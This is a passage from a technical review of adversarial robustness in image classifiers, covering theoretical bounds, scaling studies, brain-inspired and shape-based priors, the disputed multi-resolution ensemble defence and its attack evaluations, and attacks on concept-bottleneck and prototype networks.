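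Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with an effective dimension, since images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For MNIST, an effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives a minimum of one to ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that good robust models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while existing models had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call this reasoning highly speculative. They assume an effective dimension in the thousands but also cite an estimate of about 40, which would lower the requirement to roughly 560 million parameters, a size existing networks had already reached.

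A large Lipschitz constant also does not prove that a model is fragile. Dohmatob (2021) points out in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* that a function can be extremely steep in a tiny region that the data almost never reach and flat everywhere else. The paper therefore studies the average size of the input gradient, for two-layer networks in simplified settings where training is nearly linear. In one setting with finite width, memorising noise forced an average gradient of order √(n/k), where k is the number of hidden neurons, so widening the network could help. In others, including infinitely wide networks with more input dimensions than examples, the bound was √n, which even unlimited width did not remove.

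Wu and colleagues proved a further bound of order n^(1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is their dimension. It holds however many parameters a model has. If a bounded space contains enough points, some of them must be close together, and fitting their noisy labels requires a steep function. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 50,000^(1/3072), or 1.004, so the bound hardly restricts anything. It matters only when the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension.

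These bounds rise with n, but this is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that more data make robust learning easier. A model becomes less smooth when it memorises more noisy points with the same number of parameters, but a model that does not memorise the noise can use extra points to estimate the true pattern better.

### Smooth fitting and robust test error

The law of robustness concerns training error and smoothness, but users care about robust accuracy on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between those properties and robust accuracy a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, February 2026) made some progress on it, using squared error instead of classification accuracy.

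Let R be a model's ordinary training error, L its Lipschitz constant, σ² the variance of the label noise and ε an L2 budget. More and colleagues proved that the model's robust test error exceeds its robust training error by at least

σ² − (√R + Lε)².

For example, suppose a model fits its training data perfectly and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the noise variance is 0.04 and the attack budget is 0.1. An attack can move the output by at most 0.1, so it can raise the squared error on a training point to at most 0.01. The average squared error on new data is at least 0.04 even without an attack, because no model can predict the noise. The gap between training and test error under attack is therefore at least 0.03. A smooth model that has memorised noise will look more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

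They then used this gap to study how smooth such a model can be. For the whole class of functions with a given Lipschitz constant, they found the same order as Wu and colleagues, n^(1/d). When they considered only functions with small robust error, the minimum Lipschitz constant also depended on the attack budget. Neither result includes the number of parameters, so the work does not establish how large a model must be for good robust test accuracy. It also includes no experiments.

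### Why gradient descent can prefer a fragile network

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that gradient descent can limit robustness even when data and model size do not. In their task, the inputs form k clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length √d and point in nearly perpendicular directions. A two-layer network can classify new inputs correctly and resist L2 perturbations of up to √d/8. However, gradient descent, idealised as taking infinitely small steps, leads to a network that generalises well but fails against a perturbation of order √(d/k).

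A small example shows how the two solutions differ. Let d = 10,000 and k = 100, with no variation within clusters. The centre of cluster j is 100 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Clusters 1 to 50 are positive, and clusters 51 to 100 are negative.

An averaging classifier adds the first 50 values, subtracts the next 50 and outputs the sign of the result. The score is 100 at any positive centre. An attacker can reduce it to 0 by lowering each of the first 50 values by 1 and raising each of the next 50 by 1. The L2 size of this perturbation is √100 = 10. The same perturbation works against every positive input, and its opposite works against every negative one.

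A selective classifier counts a value only if it exceeds 50, so changes of 1 have no effect and the attacker needs a perturbation of size 50 or more. Both classifiers are perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs.

Gradient descent favours averaging because it tends to find small weights. Earlier theorems showed that once the training loss is low enough, gradient descent on these networks approaches a stationary point of the problem of minimising half the sum of the squared parameters while giving every training example a score of at least 1 in the correct direction. In the example, the averaging classifier needs two hidden neurons, and half the sum of its squared parameters is about 0.14. The selective classifier needs a neuron for each cluster, with a threshold to ignore small values, and the thresholds bring its total to about 100. A stationary point need not be the true minimum, but Frei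 and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every such point gives a network that is accurate and fragile.

No amount of extra width helps, and neither does extra data, at least up to a number of examples that grows faster than any power of d. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, would be robust if the clusters were tight. So the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, and the fragility comes from training.

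There are always two classes in this setting, but each may contain more or fewer kinds of input. As the number of clusters, k, grows, the perturbation needed to fool the trained network shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, while the robust network's resistance stays the same. In the example, an averaging classifier for four clusters would resist perturbations of up to 50, as the selective one does. This supports the weak form of the claim about breadth. However, the theorem requires a two-layer network and nearly perpendicular clusters, and kinds of photograph within a class, such as different breeds of dog, have much more in common than such clusters do.

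### What finer labels changed

If a network averages its clusters because the labels do not distinguish them, more detailed labels might help. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a similar task with exactly perpendicular clusters. It first proved that ordinary gradient descent from small starting weights makes each neuron's weights approach the average of the cluster centres in its class. This makes the network fragile in the same way, to perturbations of order √(d/k).

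Li and colleagues then labelled each training example with its cluster instead of its class. They trained a network to recognise all k clusters and recovered the two-class answer by comparing the total probabilities of the positive and negative clusters. Each neuron now learned a single cluster centre, and the classifier resisted perturbations of order √d, the best possible up to a constant. They also constructed a fragile network that identifies every cluster correctly, so robustness depends on gradient descent finding the robust solution as well as on the finer labels.

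The proofs require the number of dimensions, d, to be at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is around ten billion dimensions. But averaging also appeared in an experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, so the requirement probably reflects the method of proof more than a real limit.

For real images, Li and colleagues turned CIFAR-10 into a two-class task by merging its first five classes into one and its last five into the other. They did the same with MNIST by grouping the digits into odd and even. For each dataset, they trained one network on the two merged labels and another on the original ten, then converted the second network's scores into a two-class answer. The network trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy on both datasets as the L2 budget grew, although neither network had adversarial training.

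This need not contradict the experiments in which robustness fell as the number of classes grew. Those experiments also required the network to give a more specific answer, which gave an attacker more wrong answers to aim at. Here the ten classes were used only for training, and under attack the network still had to choose between only two answers.

### How far scaling has gone

The largest test of data and model size on CIFAR-10 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from image generators, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

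loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The A and B terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images, and better images lower the loss.

With good images, the best use of extra compute was to increase model size (N) and the amount of training data (D) at about the same rate. Earlier record-holders had used networks too large for their datasets. With the same training compute, a 79-million-parameter network reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one percentage point more than the 267-million-parameter network that Bartoldson and colleagues used as their reference.

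Their best network had 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy against L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. It trained on 300 million different synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set, and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Much of this computation comes from the ten-step attack in adversarial training, which makes each training step require about nine times as many operations.

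In April 2026, almost two years after its publication, this network still ranked first on RobustBench for the same dataset and budget. The 75.28% that Bunzel reported as the highest robust accuracy comes from a version with an added operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. An attack tailored to this operation lowered the figure to 73.10%. RobustBench accepts such attacks from outside researchers because its standard test can overestimate robustness.

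The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which is about where Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance. They estimated that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, around a billion times as many as their best network used. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and a better training method could change the estimate completely. But it suggests that scaling up the current method is impractical, even for a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes.

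### How people do on the same images

To compare people with the best network, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled it. On average, they got about 64% right. If they also got the other 7,371 images right, as the network did, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, about 17 points above the network's. They did much better on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so the attacks had affected people too.

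Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of these, the network made the same mistake as most of the human judges, for example because a horse now looked like another animal. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which leaves the gap between them almost unchanged.

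The human figures are rough. Only three people judged the images, all of them on the research team, and the calculation assumes they would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 images. The attacks also targeted the network, and nobody searched for the changes most likely to fool a person. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau could be a coincidence. Still, the invalid images show that a budget of 8/255 does not always preserve the true class, even though benchmark designers chose it for that purpose.

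### Where more resources would help

More data can remove the kind of shortage that Schmidt and colleagues described, but not the conflicts that persist with infinite data. Progress on CIFAR-10 suggests that extra images, even synthetic ones, reduce this shortage. A larger network can lower the minimum Lipschitz constant and may reduce superposition, which results from limited width. But on CIFAR-10 the number of parameters is probably no longer the main constraint. The best network has more than 300 million parameters, about twice the 154 million at which √(nd/p) equals 1 for the original photographs.

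Where gradient descent tends to find a fragile solution, the remedy is to change the training objective, as adversarial training and finer labels both do. Training with finer labels takes much less computation because it doesn't require generating attacks, but someone must know which distinctions matter and label the data accordingly.

If the predicted plateau comes from images whose true class the attack has altered, no amount of data, parameters or training will raise robust accuracy to 100%, because a classifier that agrees with people will disagree with the benchmark's labels on those images. Researchers would have to redefine the changes an attack may make so that they preserve the class a person sees.

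## Building human priors into a model

Adversarial training and finer labels both steer gradient descent away from fragile solutions by adding information from people that the original images and labels lack. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no model will be both robust and interpretable without human priors, which are inductive biases chosen to match how people perceive or reason.

### The argument for human priors

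Their argument has four steps:

1. Image datasets contain patterns that predict the label but that people do not use.
2. Training for accuracy rewards a classifier for using any predictive pattern, so it gives no reason to avoid these ones.
3. People decide which changes to an image are too small to matter. The images and labels do not record that decision, so a classifier trained on them alone has no reason to respect it.
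4. If a classifier relies on patterns that people cannot see, a faithful explanation must include them, and an explanation that makes sense to people must leave them out.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust and interpretable models will require "explicitly encoding human priors into the training process". Some methods instead adjust the explanations of a finished model until they look sensible, but this hides patterns the model uses, so the prior has to act during training.

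The relabelling experiments are good evidence for the first step. The second step is true of the loss but not quite of training as a whole, because the network's design and gradient descent also make some solutions more likely than others. For example, Nakkiran's network for noisy black and white images was robust after one pass through the data. Training could therefore favour robust features without anyone intending it, so "explicitly" is the least supported part of the conclusion.

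The third step makes the conclusion partly true by definition. An input counts as adversarial only if a person's judgement of it stays the same, so some information about people's judgements has to enter somewhere. But very little might be enough. A perturbation budget is a single number that already expresses a crude fact about human vision. The argument does not show how closely a model must imitate people.

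### Patterns that people cannot see

A prior that removes these patterns might also remove knowledge. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, raises this possibility through a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald seen so far is green, but it is also "grue", which means green before some future date or blue after it. People still expect the next emerald to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice properties like green because tracking them helped their ancestors survive. Buckner accepts this as a reason to start from human categories, but Quine's answer does not show that other categories would fail.

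Buckner's main example is protein folding. The deep learning system AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins the first time it entered a prediction competition. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that such systems use complex patterns spread along the whole protein chain, much like the fragile features of image classifiers. If so, a scientist who insisted on patterns that people can understand would give up the better predictions.

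Predictive success does not prove that a pattern is real. Buckner points out that the pattern may be an artefact of the method of observation. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, shows where the light source is, but the lens produced it. Some birds, by contrast, have an extra type of colour receptor and see real differences in plumage that most people miss. Buckner says that whether science should rely on features people cannot understand depends on the case.

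He suggests training models with many different methods on the same data to see whether the same feature keeps appearing, and intervening on the feature to see whether anything else changes. Li, Wang and colleagues effectively ran the first check in their 2023 comparison of four training methods. Attacks transferred poorly between methods, which suggests that the methods mostly didn't share the same fragile image features. Many fragile features may therefore be artefacts of training on labels, at least in small photographs, though the result could be different for protein folding.

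The boundary between human and alien patterns is also less sharp than the first step of the argument suggests. Buckner cites Elsayed and colleagues (2018), whose altered images fooled people with limited viewing time. He also cites Zhou and Firestone (2019), whose participants did well above chance at guessing the labels that networks had given to many adversarial images, including meaningless ones.

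This doesn't refute Ilyas and colleagues, who never claimed that fragile patterns are worthless, but it does mean that a human prior does more harm in some tasks than in others. A classifier that must agree with people about photographs may lose a few points of accuracy, but in a science where human perception is a poor guide, the prior could remove what makes the model useful.

### Adversarial training as a prior

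Ilyas and colleagues suggest viewing adversarial training as a prior on features, and they work this out for two classes with normally distributed inputs. As in Kumano's analysis, the best ordinary classifier for uncorrelated features gives each one a weight of m/v, its mean over its variance, so it relies heavily on features that hardly vary. Adversarial training with a small L2 budget leaves the means unchanged, but the classifier then behaves as if each variance were

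v′ = v/2 + 1/λ + √( v/λ + v²/4 ),

where 1/λ grows with the budget.

If two features both have mean 1 and their variances are 1 and 0.01, their ordinary weights are 1 and 100. When 1/λ is 0.5, the adjusted variances are 1.87 and 0.58, and the weights become 0.54 and 1.74. The second feature's weight drops from 100 times the first's to about three times.

The result may also explain why the input gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people. For a linear classifier, the input gradient is the weight vector. In the example, the angle between this vector and the line joining the two class means falls from 44 to 28 degrees, so the gradient points more directly from one class towards the other.

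The prior in this case is that small Euclidean distances should not matter much. People chose this prior, but it only roughly matches human vision, because people notice some small changes far more easily than others. It also gives only narrow protection. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) tested a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255. That network resisted gradient attacks better than the others they compared, but it did poorly on unaltered images and on common corruptions such as blur and noise.

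### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

Dapello and colleagues wanted a prior that copied part of the brain. They first compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 neurons in the macaque primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The better a network's internal activity predicted the neurons' responses, the more accuracy it kept under weak attacks, with a correlation of 0.85.

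The three adversarially trained networks in the sample predicted the neurons' responses better than the others, although nobody had trained them on brain data. Robustness may therefore produce V1-like features as well as result from them. Without those three networks, the correlation was still 0.73.

The researchers then built VOneNets, in which a fixed model of V1 replaces the first layers of an ordinary network. It works in three stages:

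1. A bank of filters responds to stripes of various widths and orientations at each place in the image. The researchers drew the filters' settings at random from measurements of real neurons, and training never changes them.
2. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells by turning negative responses into zero. The other half imitate complex cells by combining two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, which makes the response less sensitive to the exact position of the stripes.
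3. Each unit receives random noise with a variance equal to its activation, because real neurons respond differently each time they see the same picture. The noise stays on after training.

The rest of the network learns to classify images from the output in the usual way. The ResNet-50 version beat an ordinary ResNet-50 by 18% and the next best defence by 3.3% on an average of scores for attacked and corrupted ImageNet images, with little loss of standard accuracy. It resisted L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks better than the ordinary network, though it wasn't designed for any particular norm. However, the largest L-infinity budget was 1/255, a quarter of the usual one. The overall lead also depends on averaging attacks with corruptions, because adversarial training did better against attacks alone.

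Noise makes a network's robustness harder to test fairly, because each gradient the attacker computes is partly random. Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step and confirmed that large enough perturbations reduced accuracy to zero. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) later reported less favourable results, after putting the V1 model in front of a small three-layer network and running AutoAttack. The V1 model made the network slightly more robust, but far less so than adversarial training. Replacing the V1 model with wavelets, a standard mathematical set of filters, and adding plain Gaussian noise worked much better.

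Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, could not run AutoAttack on seven VOneNets. They suggest that earlier tests had overestimated the robustness of these models. That is plausible, but the failed runs provide no measurement of the models' robustness.

The biological details seem to improve robustness to corruptions. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) sampled the filter settings uniformly from their possible range instead of from the measured distributions, and this robustness fell by a relative 8.72%. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added the earlier stages of vision. Their RetinaNet imitates the retina and the relay between the eye and the cortex, adjusting for local brightness and contrast, and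 their EVNet places the V1 model after these stages.

The table compares each design with the same network without a front end, on a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Front end | Gain in accuracy on corrupted images, ResNet-18 | Gain in accuracy on corrupted images, VGG16 | Standard accuracy kept, ResNet-18 | Standard accuracy kept, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOneNet | 10.3% | 2.8% | – | – |
| RetinaNet | 12.7% | 13.7% | 99.3% | 97.0% |
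| EVNet | 18.1% | 20.7% | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Combining the two front ends improves robustness to corruptions more than using either alone, though by less than the sum of their separate gains, and slightly lowers standard accuracy. These figures cover only corruptions, so they don't change the weak results under AutoAttack.

### Training towards brain recordings

Training can also make a network's features more like brain activity. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, describes a network trained to classify ImageNet pictures and predict recordings from macaque V1 at the same time. The network focused more on the important parts of a picture and less on noise.

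Neural guidance uses human brain scans to train image classifiers. An extra training term pushes the network's second-to-last layer to resemble activity in one brain region, recorded while people viewed the same pictures. Researchers compared seven regions along the object-recognition pathway and found that robustness rose steadily from V1 to the most advanced region. Random signals and brain responses paired with the wrong pictures produced no comparable gain. This is good evidence that the content of the recordings matters, and that the extra term does not help merely by adding noise.

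Why it helps is less clear. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation based on spatial frequency, which measures how fine the detail in an image is. Low frequencies carry coarse outlines and high frequencies carry fine texture. Earlier work had found that people recognise objects mainly from a narrow middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, called the "human channel".

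Shao and colleagues attacked each guided network and measured which frequencies the successful perturbations used, since an attack concentrates on the frequencies the network is most sensitive to. Networks with more of the perturbation in the human channel were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation between robustness and the amount of the perturbation in a frequency range was 0.87 for the lowest frequencies, below 3.5 cycles per image, and −0.81 for the highest.

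Shao and colleagues tested whether making a network use the human channel would make it more robust, as these figures suggest. They trained new networks on ImageNet pictures, replacing 30% or 50% of the pictures with versions that kept the structure of one frequency band and scrambled the rest. The networks came to rely more on the chosen band, but favouring the human channel made them less robust, and favouring it more strongly reduced their robustness further. Favouring low frequencies helped a little at best, even though it shifted the networks' frequency use much further than neural guidance had. Favouring both bands together left the networks less robust than ordinary ones.

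The researchers conclude that frequency use is probably a by-product of more brain-like features. Scrambling trains a network in which band to use, but not which patterns within it. As evidence, most of the networks trained on scrambled pictures were hardly more brain-like than ordinary ones. The study used one small network design, 50 classes and projected gradient descent, so a different way of imposing the bias might work better. Still, it shows that a correlation of 0.98 can be a poor guide to what will make a network robust.

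### Shape over texture

Geirhos and colleagues gave the best-known case for a shape prior in their 2019 paper *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People usually classified these pictures by shape, while ordinary networks usually classified them by texture. To reduce the networks' reliance on texture, the researchers repainted the training photographs in the styles of many different paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Networks trained on these pictures relied more on shape and classified distorted images, such as noisy ones, more accurately.

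The benefit does not seem to extend to deliberate attacks. Dapello and colleagues tested a network trained on repainted pictures and on noise designed to be especially disruptive. At the time, it handled common corruptions better than any other available network, but it gained almost no robustness to gradient attacks.

Yet shape preference does correlate with robustness across existing networks. Hoak and colleagues found that scores on tests where shape and texture conflict were among the best predictors of robust accuracy. (They describe these tests as measuring a preference for texture, but a network scores higher by choosing shape.) As with spatial frequency, robust networks resemble humans in this respect, but training a network directly to prefer shape does not make it robust. Adversarial training could explain the correlation if it both makes networks robust and discourages them from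 using fine texture.

### The multi-resolution ensemble

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a classifier design, based on human vision, that appeared to match adversarial training without using it. A person never sees an object as a single still frame, because the eyes constantly make tiny movements and vision is less sharp away from the centre of gaze. Fort and Lakshminarayanan imitated this by giving the classifier several versions of each picture at once. For CIFAR images, they made copies at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, added noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour, and stacked the results into one input.

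They also combined predictions from many layers of the network. An attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves the earlier layers with mostly dog-like features. Their rule for combining the layers, CrossMax, stops a single fooled layer from deciding the result:

1. From each layer's class scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
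3. For each class, take the median across the layers, or another fixed rank such as the third highest. The class with the highest result wins.

Suppose three layers give (dog, car) scores of (5, 2), (4, 2) and (0, 20), where an attack has fooled the third. The average scores are 3 for dog and 8 for car, so plain averaging would choose car. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, which gives (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing because both are already 0. The medians are 0 for dog and −2 for car, so CrossMax chooses dog.

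Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-100 result was about five points higher than that of the best adversarially trained model. Adding light adversarial training raised the results to 78% and 51%. Attacks on the model also produced changes that people could recognise as the target class. The researchers proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people.

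Jie Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), an independent group, soon challenged the results in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They argued that the defence mostly kept the attack from finding its weaknesses through gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop giving an attacker useful directions even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. The first version of their paper reported that a tailored attack reduced robust accuracy to nearly zero.

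*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented a bug in that attack. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round limited its changes to 8/255 from the previous round's image instead of the original. The total change was therefore about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could reach 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, within days of hearing about it.

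Jie Zhang and colleagues found that the corrected attack still reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. In his January 2025 reply, Fort reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly bounded attack. His model was stronger than the demonstration version Zhang's group had attacked because it combined all 54 layers of a large network.

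The two CIFAR-100 figures do not really conflict, because the two tests used different models and the corrected one used only 100 images, which gives the 14% a margin of error of about seven points either way. Both figures are far below the original 48% and well below the roughly 43% that adversarial training had already achieved. The design probably adds some robustness, but much less than the AutoAttack result suggested.

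Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they changed what people saw. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures with a short list of possible classes, and most people called the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the model had. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that attacks with the same perturbation budget can change an image's class, so the effect is real, but two pictures are too few to show how often it explains this model's errors. The low corrected scores are evidence against the proposal that meaningful-looking attacks indicate robustness.

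### Testing defences of this kind

AutoAttack can fail badly even when no part of a defence obviously blocks gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes an ordinary, fully differentiable front end that causes severe gradient masking. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ensemble that chose at random among adversarially trained models with this front end scored 90.8% against AutoAttack but 18.2% against an attack designed for the ensemble. AutoAttack worked well on random ensembles of adversarially trained models without the front end, so randomness alone did not cause the failure.

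A standard attack is therefore only a first test of a new design. A fair test also needs an attack written for that particular defence, which averages over any randomness and gets past whatever hides the gradients. This matters most when human priors are built in as noise, fixed filters or unusual ways of combining layers, because these alter the gradients that standard attacks follow.

The attack needs checking as well. Comparing each final image with its original would have exposed the bug in the first attack by the second round. The two sides also tested different versions of the defence on different images, so their figures were not comparable. A released model and a fixed set of test images would have settled the matter sooner.

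### Whether human likeness brings robustness

Hoak and colleagues tested whether models that are more human-like in general are harder to attack, rather than adding one prior at a time. They took 118 ImageNet models and their scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public library of comparisons with biological vision. Some benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from primate brains, some compare its answers with people's, and the rest measure performance on tasks such as classifying distorted pictures. The researchers then ran AutoAttack on the models with L-infinity perturbation limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255.

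Average likeness to the brain explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Average likeness to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest budget and was not significantly related to robust accuracy at the larger ones. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness. The performance tasks explained the most variation, up to 27%.

This seems to contradict Dapello and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.85, which corresponds to about 72% of the variation. But they used only V1 recordings made while monkeys viewed textures and noise, and Hoak and colleagues also found V1 and V2 responses to textures among the strongest individual predictors. Similarity to early vision may correlate with robustness while similarity to later stages and to behaviour adds little. In neural guidance, by contrast, more advanced regions helped more, so comparisons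 between existing models may be a poor guide to the effects of training on brain data. The small perturbation budgets also limit the findings, because nearly all the models they separate would score zero at 4/255.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse question, whether robust models classify images as people do, using four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, the researchers searched for pictures that the two confidently put in different classes, such as lion and garbage truck. The search adjusted the inputs of an image generator, so the pictures contained object-like forms instead of noise. It used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. The researchers made 1,008 pictures and had ten of the 60 participants choose between the two classes for each one.

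The four classifiers agreed with individual participants 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, compared with 85.0% to 86.8% for the majority choice of the other participants. Even on pictures that all ten participants classified the same way, the classifiers did no better than chance.

Chance performance is not as bad as it sounds, because the two classifiers disagreed on every picture. Each participant therefore sided with exactly one of them, and the average over all four classifiers had to be about 50%. It is more informative that no classifier stood out. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues found that a classifier that judged the pictures as people do would have scored about 86% to 88%, and the others would have scored lower.

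Classifiers that the search had not targeted give a better measure of the gap. Seventeen other robust models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The models with higher standard or robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

All 21 models in the study were robust, so the study cannot show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to human judgement. A 2020 experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, which Reznik and colleagues cite, suggests that it does. On digits and CIFAR-10, people tended to agree with the robust model when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Adversarial training directly constrains only how a network responds to small changes to natural images, which would explain why a robust network can still put its class boundaries where people would not.

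### Costs in breadth and unforeseen attacks

These priors differ in how much their designers must know about an attack beforehand. Adversarial training requires them to specify a norm and a perturbation budget, while the V1 front end does not. The V1 front end improved resistance to attacks under three norms and to several kinds of corruption, but the improvement against strong attacks was small. The 2024 survey of cognitive models describes an ensemble of V1 models, each tuned to one type of attack or corruption. Such an ensemble could offer more protection, but only against the types its designers included.

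A prior can also reduce one weakness while increasing another. According to the survey, removing the high-frequency filters from the V1 front end made the network more robust to blur but less robust to gradient attacks. Shao and colleagues note that attackers can also find successful low-frequency perturbations, so a network that depends on coarse outlines is not necessarily safe.

The effect of these priors on breadth depends on which kind of breadth is meant. The front ends and shape training both improved accuracy on corrupted images, a gain in breadth across changed conditions. On fresh data from the same source, the front ends reduced accuracy by a few per cent at most, less than adversarial training does. None of these studies measured the effect on the number of classes or tasks, or on zero-shot range, where adversarial training did the most harm to CLIP.

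Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a larger gain over earlier models on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes, and they took this as a sign that their approach would suit harder datasets. The corrected attack reduced accuracy to 14% on CIFAR-100 and 11% on CIFAR-10, a difference well within the margin of error for a test on 100 images. Both scores were below those of adversarial training.

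## Attacks on models designed to be interpretable

Some networks have a human prior built into their structure, in that they reach every decision through steps a person can read. Many people assumed that these networks would also be harder to fool, but Baniecki and Biecek (2025) point out in *Birds look like cars* that nobody had tested this comprehensively. Most of the tests since then use one collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Suppose a network has to identify one of these species, the least auklet, a small seabird with dark wings, a pale belly and a short bill.

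### Two ways to identify a bird

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. To identify a bird's species from a photograph x, a recognition network g first gives each concept on a fixed list, such as "white belly" or "short bill", a score between 0 and 1. A simpler classifier f then predicts the species from those scores alone, so the output is f(g(x)). The classifier is usually linear, which lets a user see how much each concept contributed to the prediction. If a concept score is wrong, the user can correct it and f will recompute the species.

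Suppose f compares the least auklet with the black-footed albatross, a larger dark-winged seabird, as follows:

auklet score = black wings + white belly + 2 × short bill

albatross score = 2 × black wings + 2 × hooked bill

If the recognition network gives the auklet photograph 0.8 for black wings, 0.8 for white belly, 0.9 for short bill and 0.1 for hooked bill, auklet scores higher, 3.4 to 1.8.

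The human prior is that the named concepts contain everything relevant to the species. This rules out tasks for which nobody can list the relevant concepts, and distinguishing a species that differs only in an unlisted trait requires adding to the list. Sinha and Zhang (2025) add in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that labelling every concept by hand is very expensive. Newer concept-based models use language models for some of this work, and some now cover ImageNet.

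A prototype network needs no concept labels. The best-known design, ProtoPNet (2019), works like this:

1. A network converts the photograph into a grid of vectors, one for each region.
2. It compares each region's vector z with stored vectors called prototypes. Each prototype p comes from a patch of a training photograph.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity found anywhere in the photograph.
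4. A final layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to score each species.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, give the similarity as

s(z, p) = log( (‖z − p‖₂ + 1) / (‖z − p‖₂ + c) ),

where c is a tiny constant. A distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a distance of 0.02 gives about 3.9. To explain its answer, the network displays the best-matching regions beside the training patches, for example the auklet's head beside the head of another auklet.

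This design is based on the idea that people recognise things by comparing their parts with remembered examples. It suits tasks in which small regions distinguish the classes. Step 3 discards the number and position of the matches, so the final layer cannot use them. Baniecki and Biecek also criticise research on prototype networks for keeping to datasets of birds and cars. They could not run the standard robustness benchmarks because nobody had trained these networks on ImageNet.

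### Changing the concepts but not the species

Suppose an attacker changes the auklet photograph so that the score for "white belly" drops from 0.8 to 0.4. The model still predicts auklet, by a score of 3.0 to 1.8. But if the model reports only concepts with scores of at least 0.5, its explanation no longer includes the white belly.

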